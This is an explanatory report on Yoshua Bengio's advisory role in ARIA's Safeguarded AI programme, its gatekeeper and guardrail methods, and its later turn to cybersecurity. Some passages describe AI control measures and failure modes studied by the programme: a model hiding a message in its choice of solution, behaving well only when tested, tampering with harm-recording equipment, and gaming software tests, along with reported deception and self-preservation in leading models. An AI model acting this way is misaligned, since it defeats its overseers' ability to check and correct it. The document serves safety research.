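# Yoshua Bengio's role as Scientific Director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

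## What was Bengio appointed to do, and why did Bengio accept?

Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's AI systems. In August 2024 he became Scientific Director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aimed to give AI systems numerical safety guarantees like those people already expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Bengio's job was to advise, while David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", ran the programme and selected its projects as Programme Director. A little over a year later, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, one of the two parts Bengio was to concentrate on. By then he had also founded LawZero, a non-profit that pursues related research.

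### ARIA, Dalrymple and the gatekeeper

Parliament created ARIA to fund research that is likely to fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. The agency has £800 million in funding over five years and is often compared with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the technology news site TNW in *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). Safeguarded AI, ARIA's second programme, began in April 2024. Its budget was £59 million over four years, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Dalrymple had previously co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, worked at Twitter and, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy.

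Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for the programme, that existing safety work can find dangers but cannot rule them out. In an evaluation, for example, which is a common method, testers put a finite list of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, which reveals little about questions that are not on the list. In red-teaming, another common method, skilled people try to provoke the worst outputs they can, but they cannot try everything, and their labour is hard to scale up. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Very little research money was going into such guarantees, because most people in the field thought them either impossible or too slow and costly to be useful.

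Dalrymple's proposed way to get one was the gatekeeper, a set of AI capabilities that checks another AI's proposed actions or products before anyone relies on them. Human experts, with AI assistants, first write a world model, an explicit mathematical description of part of the world, such as a power grid, that can predict the effects of an action. They also write a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. An example in the earlier version of *Safeguarded AI* (2024) requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have stayed unharmed if the AI had done nothing. A powerful AI then searches for a solution and a proof certificate, which is evidence that the solution meets the specification within that world model. A program small enough for people to verify by hand checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI that produced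 it.

The certificate's guarantee holds only within the world model, so even a valid certificate offers no protection against a type of grid failure that the model leaves out. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, and wanted the models written in a language that people could read.

Dalrymple split the work into three Technical Areas, each of which was to answer a different sceptic:

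- **TA1 (tools)** would build the language and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates, against the objection that nobody can formally define safety in the real world.
- **TA2 (machine learning)** would adapt leading AI models to help write the world models and to train controllers with proven safety limits, against the objection that such controllers could never compete with ordinary AI.
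- **TA3 (applications)** would put the results to work in fields such as electricity balancing and clinical trials, against the objection that no one would adopt them.

### The appointment

ARIA announced Bengio's appointment on 7 August 2024. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), Bengio would work with the programme's team and the researchers it funded, and would advise on the science and strategy of every part of the programme, especially TA3 and TA2. The newsletter version of the announcement described Bengio as supporting work that Dalrymple led.

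Those two areas matched what ARIA needed that month. It was inviting applications for the first phase of TA3, worth £5.4 million, and looking for people to set up the organisation that would carry out TA2, a single UK non-profit that could be new or affiliated to an existing body. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) promised this effort the support of the programme team, "in particular" Dalrymple and Bengio. ARIA later set the TA2 award at £18 million, close to a third of the programme's budget. In the programme plan, Dalrymple had listed as an open question whether TA2 would attract strong enough participants, either already in the UK or willing to move there. Bengio had won the Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, and must have seemed likely to help attract them, although ARIA did not give recruitment as a reason for the appointment.

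The reason ARIA gave was a shared research aim. Bengio was then working on an agenda called Cautious Scientist AI, which sought efficient ways to give high assurance that an AI system would not take harmful actions. ARIA said this work "aligns closely" with Safeguarded AI. ARIA made that judgement while introducing a new colleague, but there is independent support for it. In a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio was already asking how to get numerical guarantees of safety from Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities of competing explanations given the data. When the programme launched in April 2024, TNW reported that Dalrymple's plan built on an approach that Bengio had endorsed. A month later, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which defined a family of methods that combine a world model, a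 safety specification and a verifier. ARIA cited the paper as describing both Dalrymple's approach and Bengio's.

Bengio and Dalrymple were already collaborating when the August announcement gave Bengio his title, but they had different methods in mind. Dalrymple's first plan relied on proofs, while Bengio hoped to estimate the probability of harm.

### Bengio's reasons

Bengio gave his reasons for accepting in an interview, in which Dalrymple also took part, that MIT Technology Review published the same month as ARIA's announcement. The announcement contains no statement from Bengio.

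Bengio told the magazine that the world is racing into a fog that may hide a precipice, and presented the programme's research as a way to build tools for seeing ahead. The argument is that such tools are worth funding because nobody can yet tell whether the precipice exists. Bengio (2025) used a similar image in a May 2025 essay for TIME, which asked readers to picture a family driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in fog, with no signposts or guardrails. The image expresses a general view of AI development, which would have been an equally good reason to join another safety project.

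A more specific reason was that AI companies have no mathematical guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. In a 2023 blog post that TNW quoted, Bengio had already contrasted AI with bridges, drugs and nuclear plants, whose makers can quantify their safety. On 29 August 2024, three weeks after the appointment, he explained in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* why testing cannot provide that guarantee. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a passed test proves much less, because conditions may change after release, attackers may be more inventive than the testers, and an AI may recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. The first two points are nearly the same as Dalrymple's complaint about evaluations and red-teaming. The August post does not mention ARIA, so it is evidence of the problem Bengio wanted to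 solve but only indirect evidence of why he took this job.

Bengio also argued that only AI can check AI systems of this complexity. The gatekeeper is based on this premise, which raises the question of how to check the gatekeeper itself. Dalrymple's design uses a proof certificate. Finding a proof may be far beyond human ability, but a simple program can check a finished one. This works only where a proof can be found, and Dalrymple conceded in the revised plan that this was uncertain.

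The last reason was a wish for international cooperation. Bengio was already leading the "State of the Science" report on the risks of advanced AI, which grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute. In the December 2023 talk, Bengio had said that to avoid catastrophe the world needed a technical solution to keeping AI under control, with investment from governments and not just companies. It also needed coordination, since a solution is of little use if some developers ignore it.

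Safeguarded AI spent public money on the technical problem and planned joint workshops, research visits, working groups and information-sharing with counterparts abroad. Dalrymple also had a theory of how the research could bring about coordination. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he argued that it would be rational for rivals to agree to take the safer path together if governments and companies came to believe that AI with numerical guarantees could make superhuman systems safe to use within 15 years, and could meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In 2024, he thought they expected this approach to take about 30 years of research and deliver 3% of the value, which in the model made cooperation not even desirable. The figures are illustrative and the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, but the argument shows why an adviser who cared about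 international agreement might see a research programme as a means to it.

### What the work involved

The most detailed public account of Bengio's duties is in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals that opened TA2 on 2 April 2025. ARIA offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months planning the new organisation. During that time, each team could have at least two meetings of about 90 minutes with Dalrymple and Bengio. Teams that missed the April deadline could submit a shorter proposal until 17 August. They could not get planning money, but if ARIA liked their proposal, they would meet the programme team, including Bengio. The call also directed applicants to a recorded conversation about TA2 between Bengio, Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist and later its Programme Director, with Adam Marblestone as outside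 moderator.

These meetings probably covered much more than machine learning. ARIA wanted each team to explain how it would build world models, reason from them, verify that a plan was safe and train an AI to act within the limits. It also asked how the organisation would choose its board, keep future profits from distorting its mission, and prevent its technology from leaking. The final application required at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. ARIA set such demanding terms because it thought a successful TA2 would produce capabilities open to serious misuse, since an AI that reliably meets any specification will also meet a malicious one.

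Bengio's documented role was advisory and did not include the power to choose the winner. At ARIA, each Programme Director directs the review, selection and funding of projects, and must justify the recommendations internally. Internal and external expert reviewers give independent views, and the Programme Directors meet the shortlisted applicants. The call gives the Scientific Director no vote or veto. Bengio may well have influenced Dalrymple's judgement of the teams, and could have served as a reviewer.

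Neither ARIA nor Bengio has published how many hours he spent in the post, what subjects he advised on, or any specific recommendation he made. The April 2025 call describes the meetings on offer, but how many took place is not public.

Around the time of Bengio's appointment, Dalrymple revised the plan for TA2 to admit systems that estimate probabilities using a world model. The earlier version had insisted on strictly proven limits. The change brought the programme closer to Bengio's own research, so Bengio might have urged it. But Dalrymple attributed the revisions to public feedback and discussions with unnamed experts, and the May 2024 paper had already counted both kinds of method as guaranteed safe AI. Bengio could have influenced the change as a co-author of that paper, before becoming Scientific Director, or could have had no direct part in it.

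## How did the programme and Bengio's own research each propose to judge an action safe?

In the original Safeguarded AI plan, an AI's action counted as safe only if it came with a proof that held within the experts' world model, so that model had to be accurate enough to stand in for reality. Bengio's method uses a neural network to weigh many competing theories of the world, and a guardrail blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible gives it too high a probability of harm. The set of theories must be broad enough to include the true one.

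### The original workflow

For balancing an electricity grid, for example, AI assistants help the engineers build the world model by pulling physical data out of spreadsheets and drawings, extracting equations from scientific papers and suggesting corrections. Dalrymple wanted the modelling language to handle two kinds of uncertainty. The model uses probabilities where the engineers can estimate them, as with tomorrow's wind. Otherwise, it lists the possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and a proof has to cover even the worst one.

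The specification typically states that if the grid starts in one condition, the probability of its reaching a later condition stays within a given range. To give an invented example, it might state that if reserves are above a certain level at noon, the probability of a blackout by one o'clock is below one in a million.

The more powerful AI designs the grid's controller and searches for a proof certificate. It works in a sealed environment because it may be too dangerous to release. If the checker finds a fault, it returns an error message or a counterexample, and the AI tries again. Under ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals, the certificate must also show that the solution is unique, presumably because an AI choosing among many valid solutions could hide a message or a side effect in its choice.

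Checking continues once the controller is running, because the real grid may depart from the model. A monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions, and a fast verifier can check individual decisions. If verification fails, a backup policy takes over, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations.

### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and Bengio both accepted guarantees weaker than proof. Their joint paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, allows the verifier to provide a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes correct as computing power grows. It requires the world model to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification.

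The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

- World models run from level 0, no model at all, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. At level 2, machine learning produces a range of cause-and-effect models, which people test against known science. At level 3, experts audit the models in full.
- Specifications run from level 0, none, to level 7, a complete account of everything humans want. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3.
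- Verifiers run from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. A level 6 verifier would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 7 adds a search that starts with the most worrying cases, level 8 a measure of how much remains unchecked after a finite run, and level 9 a proven limit on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple, Bengio and their co-authors concluded in their paper that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Yet Dalrymple's 2024 revision of the programme's plan made level 7 methods eligible for TA2 funding.

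### Bengio's cautious theories

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, from February 2024, starts with a weakness of ordinary machine learning. Training tends to settle on one explanation that fits the data and ignore others that fit equally well. The resulting system can be confidently wrong in a new situation, which is intolerable if the question is whether an action will kill people.

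Bengio's alternative considers many theories at once, each written as a computer program. Shorter programs get a higher prior probability. As data comes in, each theory's posterior probability rises or falls according to how well it explains the data, and only a tiny fraction remain plausible. The AI rejects any action that at least one plausible theory predicts will cause major harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the AI will reject every action that the true theory predicts will cause major harm.

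Dalrymple wanted people to define harm formally, whereas Bengio would have them describe it in ordinary language, perhaps with the help of a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The AI would then take every plausible interpretation of that description into account.

Nobody can compute all these probabilities exactly, so Bengio proposed amortised inference, which means training a neural network in advance to approximate them quickly. A larger network that trains for longer should come closer to the exact posterior, so extra computing power should improve safety. If the network treats a false theory as plausible, the AI is only too cautious, but if it overlooks a true one, the AI may approve a disastrous action. Sampling theories from the network will not reveal the second error, because the network almost never generates the theory it has overlooked. Bengio suggested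 searching beyond the theories the network tends to generate, and making sure that it considers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that humans had missed too.

### The 2024 bounds

Six months later, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned this rule into theorems. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is outvoted. Listening to the most worried member is always safe, but gives too much weight to members with implausible theories. The theorems establish how plausible a theory must be before its warning should count.

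The simpler theorem covers independent observations from the same unchanging source, like repeated rolls of one die. Each theory's posterior is multiplied by the probability of harm it gives the action, and the theory with the largest product is the cautious one. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one the cautious theory gives. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so another theory can have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm. The theorem assumes that the theories form a finite or infinite list with no duplicates, and that the true theory is on it with a prior probability above zero. It does not give the number of observations needed.

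An agent's own actions change what it observes, so its data are rarely independent. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, but for any small number δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. A low enough plausibility cutoff is therefore likely to keep the true theory in consideration.

The general theorem uses this fact. Theories are ranked by posterior, and a theory is admitted if its posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest probability of harm among the admitted theories is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This holds at every moment and for every action. The theorem again requires the true theory to have a non-zero prior, and the size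 of that prior now matters, because a smaller prior requires a smaller α.

The guardrail's decision depends heavily on the cutoff. In an invented example, three theories assess an action, and the guardrail blocks any action with a probability of harm above 0.05.

| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
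| B | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0117, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. With a cutoff of 0.05, the general rule admits only A and B, the worst case is 0.02, and the guardrail again allows the action. With a cutoff of 0.005, the rule also admits C, the worst case rises to 0.9, and the guardrail blocks the action. The rule for independent data also blocks it, because C has the largest product (0.009).

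The right cutoff depends on how much confidence one wants. If each theory starts with a prior of one third, a cutoff of 0.05 supports a guarantee with just under 85% confidence, and a cutoff of 0.005 supports one with just under 98.5%. These percentages are the chance that the true theory stays among those admitted, not the chance that the action is safe.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game small enough for exact calculation. In each round, an agent picks one of ten arms on a slot machine. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden code determines which features raise the average reward. There are 1,024 possible codes, all equally likely at the start, and each corresponds to a theory. The agent favours arms it expects to give high rewards, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the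 episode ends. The game imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

The team compared guardrails based on the two theorems with one that used the average over all theories and one that was given the true theory. With a strict limit on risk, the averaging guardrail prevented every death. With looser limits, the agent died often and generally earned less than it did under the guardrail given the true theory. Even that guardrail allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because small risks add up. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

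The performance of the guardrail based on the general theorem depended heavily on its cutoff. It rejected almost every arm when the cutoff was close to zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little, and it rejected so few when the cutoff was close to one that the agent often died. At cutoffs in between, it did about as well as the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A separate test included arms with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, which are the most important for a guardrail to reject, and with high cutoffs the guardrail usually underestimated their danger.

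These results agree with the theorem but are not encouraging for its practical use. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a guarantee with 95% confidence needs a cutoff below about 0.00005, and at that level the guardrail would probably forbid nearly every action. At cutoffs that let the agent earn a reasonable reward, the theorem's guarantee is likely to be much weaker.

A real system would face further problems, because it would have to replace the exact calculations with a neural network and find the most worrying plausible theory in the moment before each action. Bengio and colleagues also asked how to stop the agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. Their treatment of tampering, where an agent interferes with the equipment that records harm, is more hopeful. Until the first interference, the theory that harm is whatever the equipment records fits the data as well as the true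 theory. With a low enough cutoff, the guardrail will very probably consider both. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block even the first attempt.

### Where the two methods met

Bengio saw the two methods as complementary from the start. In the February 2024 post, he wrote that it would be "even better" to have a neural network prove that no plausible theory predicts serious harm, and said that his collaborator Dalrymple had proposed to explore this. By April 2025, ARIA's call for proposals allowed both methods. It set four objectives for TA2: (a) building the world model, (b) reasoning from it correctly, (c) verifying that a plan is safe and (d) training an AI to act within the limits. Teams could pursue (b) with either amortised inference or neural networks that guide exact algorithms.

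For objective (c), ARIA would accept either proof certificates or amortised inference whose guarantees hold only as computing power grows without limit. In the call, ARIA also suggested estimating a bound on the probability that an action causes a violation, and rejecting the action if the bound exceeds a threshold. This is the guardrail in Bengio's paper.

The limit matters because no real computer reaches it, so at any given moment the network may still be missing the one theory that predicts a disaster. A proof certificate avoids this problem because a valid one holds in full as soon as it is produced, but its weakness is the world model it relies on.

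### Can a model stand in for the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that this weakness is severe. Formal verification deduces its conclusions from a complete set of rules, which sciences such as chemistry and biology lack. Dickson gave the example of the Perseverance lander, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Biologists cannot yet identify much of the genetic material in the human body, so they are far from having a model that could certify effects on human health.

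Dalrymple, Bengio and their co-authors had anticipated the objection in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and gave three replies. One is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. For instance, if the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved over 100 steps holds in reality with a probability of at least 90%. The reasoning is correct, but it depends on the 0.1% bound, which is a claim about the world that no proof within the model can establish.

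They also argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That may well be true, but the programme needed models that people can read and audit, and people may not be able to read or audit an AI's own understanding of the world. They concede in the paper that it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both readable and highly accurate.

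The remaining reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has written down. But it supports only the claim that the method is better than the alternatives, which is weaker than "guaranteed" suggests.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, gave a fuller answer in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can be reliable without being exact, as long as the range of possibilities it allows includes what really happens. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann's example was a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the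 bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But as Ammann acknowledged, nobody had proved a limit on the error in that simplification, so the robot is evidence that rough models can be useful, but not that they can support guarantees.

Critics replied that a range wide enough to be safe would often be too wide to be useful. In the discussion of Ammann's post, one critic called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another commenter asked how anyone would build such a model for human psychology. The framework paper suggests listing the ways a person might behave and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. Few plans would meet that requirement, because people can do almost anything.

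Ammann's case for monitoring is stronger than that of the same critic, who thought it pointless to monitor a system that already had a guarantee. The guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor checks whether the model still fits reality. Monitoring can also make the proof easier. If a cautious backup controller is standing by, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system for the next few steps, not that the main controller will always be safe.

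The objection therefore applies most strongly to a general-purpose AI that deals with people, and much less to a controller for a power grid. Dalrymple chose the programme's applications accordingly, favouring fields where scientists already understand the main processes and where small measurement errors do not ruin the predictions.

Bengio's method doesn't rely on a single model, but it faces a form of the same objection, because its theorems assume that the true theory is among those considered. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories considered put its chance of heads at 60% and 40%. As the tosses continue, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. The critical note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* praises the paper for stating its assumptions honestly, but asks whether anyone could enforce them without already having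 the safety they are supposed to establish.

Bengio's answer is to include every possible computer program in the list. The true theory is then much more likely to be on it, but the prior is spread very thinly. In the February 2024 proposal, each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior. A true theory that took 100 bits to write down, about as much as a dozen characters of text, would start with a prior of around 10⁻³⁰, and the cutoff would have to be lower still. The guardrail might then have to take into account a vast number of strange theories, some of which would predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio hoped to shorten the descriptions by letting theories refer to existing human knowledge instead of restating it. Even so, Bengio and colleagues named excessive caution first among the open problems. They tentatively proposed having a mentor show the agent which actions are harmless.

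## What happened to the role when the programme changed course?

ARIA cancelled TA2 (machine learning) before choosing anyone to carry it out, so Bengio's probability methods were never tried there. Over the following months, ARIA redirected TA3 (applications) towards cybersecurity, and Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann. Neither ARIA nor Bengio appears to have said publicly whether he is still Scientific Director.

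### An £18 million grant with strict conditions

ARIA opened the competition for the TA2 grant on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. It planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. In the call for proposals, ARIA said it would fund only a non-profit based in the UK. It excluded companies and universities because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security, though either could set up a separate non-profit with its own board. Applicants had to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere, equal to a fifth of ARIA's grant.

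The winner would have to work in a secure environment to prevent leaks of its models or even its ideas for algorithms. In its earlier request for expressions of interest, ARIA had suggested keeping most inventions as trade secrets. ARIA was trying to found an institution as much as to buy research, and it allowed each proposal up to 40 pages for organisational questions and up to 10 for technical ones.

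The rest of the programme was built around this institution, which was to approve the requirements for some of the TA1 (tools) software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in August or September 2027. The TA3 teams were to test the institution's AI in their own fields and deliver working products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

In April 2025, when ARIA offered planning money to the first teams, it warned that it might not award the £18 million at all if no team inspired enough confidence. It also asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf AI already performed on each technical objective, then forecast the improvement over two years from both general progress in AI and their own work. The request anticipated the eventual reason for cancelling, because there was little point in paying for a dedicated team if general progress would deliver most of the improvement.

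### Why ARIA stopped the selection

Dalrymple came to that conclusion around the October deadline. He explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview that ARIA published on 28 November. Over the previous 12 months, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple said he was responding to a trend across the last four or five models rather than a single surprise. He now expected many of the capabilities that TA2 was meant to build to "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

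At first it did not occur to Dalrymple that ARIA could abandon the process so close to the deadline. Then he mentioned to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably select no team, and the technology officer asked why they did not simply stop. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive in a call soon afterwards.

The forecast of zero awards probably did not reflect the quality of the applicants. ARIA had scheduled its review of the proposals for 27 October, and Dalrymple's reason would have applied to any team, however good. In April, ARIA had warned of a different risk, that no team would be good enough.

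Stopping early spared ARIA a review that would probably have ended in no award, and freed £18 million for other work. But the decision came late for the applicants. ARIA had already paid what it called "a handful of teams" to plan their organisations, and the planning period was due to end at about the time of the deadline. Dalrymple did not say in the interview how many proposals ARIA had received or what became of the planned organisations.

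His forecast has held up well for software. In May 2026, Ammann cited a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. A model that can do this is also likely to help write world models and search for proofs, which were large parts of TA2.

The forecast is less convincing for the part of TA2 closest to Bengio's research. His amortised inference relies on probability estimates that become correct as computing power grows. A general-purpose model may get much better at writing code without acquiring that property, and AI companies have no obvious commercial reason to add it. Dalrymple spoke of "many" capabilities arriving by default but did not discuss this one. ARIA had also wanted TA2 to provide a non-profit with a board bound to act for humanity as a whole,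 which better commercial models would not supply.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

Dalrymple wanted to use the freed resources to widen TA1. Its tools had been meant mainly for proving that controllers of physical systems were safe, and would now also cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents working together. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, one mathematically proven to meet its specification. It would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet.

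He gave two reasons for the shift. If AI was going to change society sooner, the programme had to show results sooner, and trying out new software is much quicker than trying out a new way of running a grid. People would also need better tools for overseeing AI systems that carried out long research projects by themselves.

Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the programme's tools, which ARIA would release as open source. A model can learn to pass a set of software tests without solving the underlying problem, but a proof checker is much harder to fool because the proof must cover every case. Better models would in turn make the tools more useful. ARIA had always planned to publish the TA1 tools, whereas TA2 was meant to be the secretive part of the programme. Cancelling TA2 therefore made the programme more open, but also more dependent on what commercial developers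 chose to build.

Early in 2026, ARIA cancelled TA3's planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It had planned to narrow the physical applications to between two and four areas by July 2026. Projects it had already funded could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. One existing project, led by the start-up HASH, is about supply chains for medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how these supply chains work.

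ARIA said it made this change because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that the most dangerous AI systems might not become openly available. TA3 was meant to show that sealing off the most powerful AI and releasing only products that passed the gatekeeper's checks was much safer than letting the public talk to the AI directly. That demonstration would have mattered most if developers were still deciding whether to release their most dangerous systems.

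That weakens the argument that demonstrating a gatekeeper would keep dangerous AI contained, and gives more reason to protect the systems that such AI might be used to attack. A gatekeeper could still be useful, because a grid operator would still want proof that a controller was safe.

### Ammann's programme

By 30 April 2026, Dalrymple had become Technical Advisor and Ammann had become Programme Director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a normal result of the agency's fixed terms. Programme Directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, and Dalrymple had served almost three. This explains the timing but not why his term was not extended. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began and, according to ARIA, had in effect been running it alongside him.

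She published a new plan in May 2026, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0*, which moved the £18 million from machine learning to tools. It also dropped the number TA3, so TA2 now means applications. The programme is still due to finish at the end of 2027.

Ammann also gave up one of the programme's original political aims, building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. She wrote that timely international consensus on this had become less likely, and that the programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient. International cooperation had been one of Bengio's reasons for supporting this kind of research, and Dalrymple had once argued that the prospect of gatekeepers could make it rational for rivals to cooperate. Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what governments and standards bodies think is possible.

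Her plan keeps much of the original method, including limits on the probability of harm, proof certificates and backup controllers. Amortised inference, which ARIA had named in 2025 as one route to verification, does not appear in the plan.

Ammann acknowledged that relying on other developers' models also creates a risk. The tools are designed so that nobody has to trust an AI blindly, but how much an AI helps still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. She listed as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

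The new applications work started with a call for proposals in May 2026. ARIA said in SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that £20 million was available. "Blue teams" would build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and a "red team" would attack it. Each blue team would receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and the red team £2 million to £3 million, according to the funding notice *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* from Innovate UK Business Connect. The teams would work in eight-week sprints so that they could raise their ambitions as AI improved.

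On its funding page in December 2026, ARIA said it would announce the successful teams in the coming months. It was also accepting further proposals from blue teams on a rolling basis.

This work has a good precedent in an earlier DARPA programme called HACMS, whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. But the proofs were expensive to write, because the effort grows quickly with the size of the software. Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of that work. Proving software secure is an easier problem than the one Bengio and Dalrymple began with, since people can describe a piece of software far more completely than a hospital or a human mind. Success would show that AI can help with such proofs, but would reveal much less about whether anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a general-purpose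 AI.

### Bengio's post after the changes

By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled one of the two areas that Bengio was to concentrate on and redirected the other to cybersecurity. There would be no TA2 organisation for him to advise, and the new plan did not explicitly include the method he had spent years developing. He could still have advised on the tools or on cybersecurity, so the appointment did not have to end, but the programme had dropped most of the work that had made him an obvious choice.

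The last clear evidence that Bengio held the post comes from the April 2025 call, in which ARIA named him as Scientific Director and promised that successful teams would meet him, even if they applied as late as 17 August. Dalrymple did not mention him in the November interview. Ammann's plan does not name him either, although its reading list includes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio wrote with Dalrymple and others.

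Bengio is also missing from the team lists on ARIA's website in June and November 2026. This is not strong evidence that he had left, because the April 2025 list also omitted him, and ARIA was offering applicants meetings with him that month.

Yoshua Bengio's biographies have a similar gap. In November 2026 his website listed many positions, including membership of a United Nations advisory board and the post of Scientific Director at LawZero, but none at ARIA. This may mean that the ARIA post had ended, but LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio* page already omitted ARIA from his affiliations in September 2025, before the TA2 deadline.

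Bengio may have resigned, his appointment may have lapsed, or he may still hold the title. ARIA's appointment notice gave no end date, and the fixed terms ARIA has described apply to Programme Directors. A dated statement from ARIA or Bengio, or a declaration of interests, would settle the matter, but none appears to be public.

There is no public evidence that Bengio proposed the change of course, opposed it or left because of it. Dalrymple said that he, Ammann and two ARIA executives made the decision. They may have consulted Bengio without saying so. Bengio's work at LawZero does not show that he left in protest, because he had founded it before ARIA stopped the TA2 selection.

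## How does Bengio's Scientist AI work at LawZero differ from Safeguarded AI?

At LawZero, Bengio wants to train a new kind of AI that gives honest probabilities for statements in ordinary language. Safeguarded AI relies on formal models and on proofs that a small program can check. Most of this difference already existed in 2024, when ARIA still planned to support both methods. The difference grew when ARIA cancelled TA2 (machine learning).

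### From the 2025 paper to LawZero

In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argued that companies were building AI agents whose goals nobody could reliably control, and proposed Scientist AI as a safer alternative. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Neither part would have goals of its own. Scientists could use the system in their research, and it could also act as a guardrail on companies' agents.

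Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 to build Scientist AI. According to LawZero (2025), he did so because of evidence that leading models were developing dangerous behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, he chose a non-profit to keep the research away from commercial pressure, and doubted that companies like OpenAI would stay true to their original missions.

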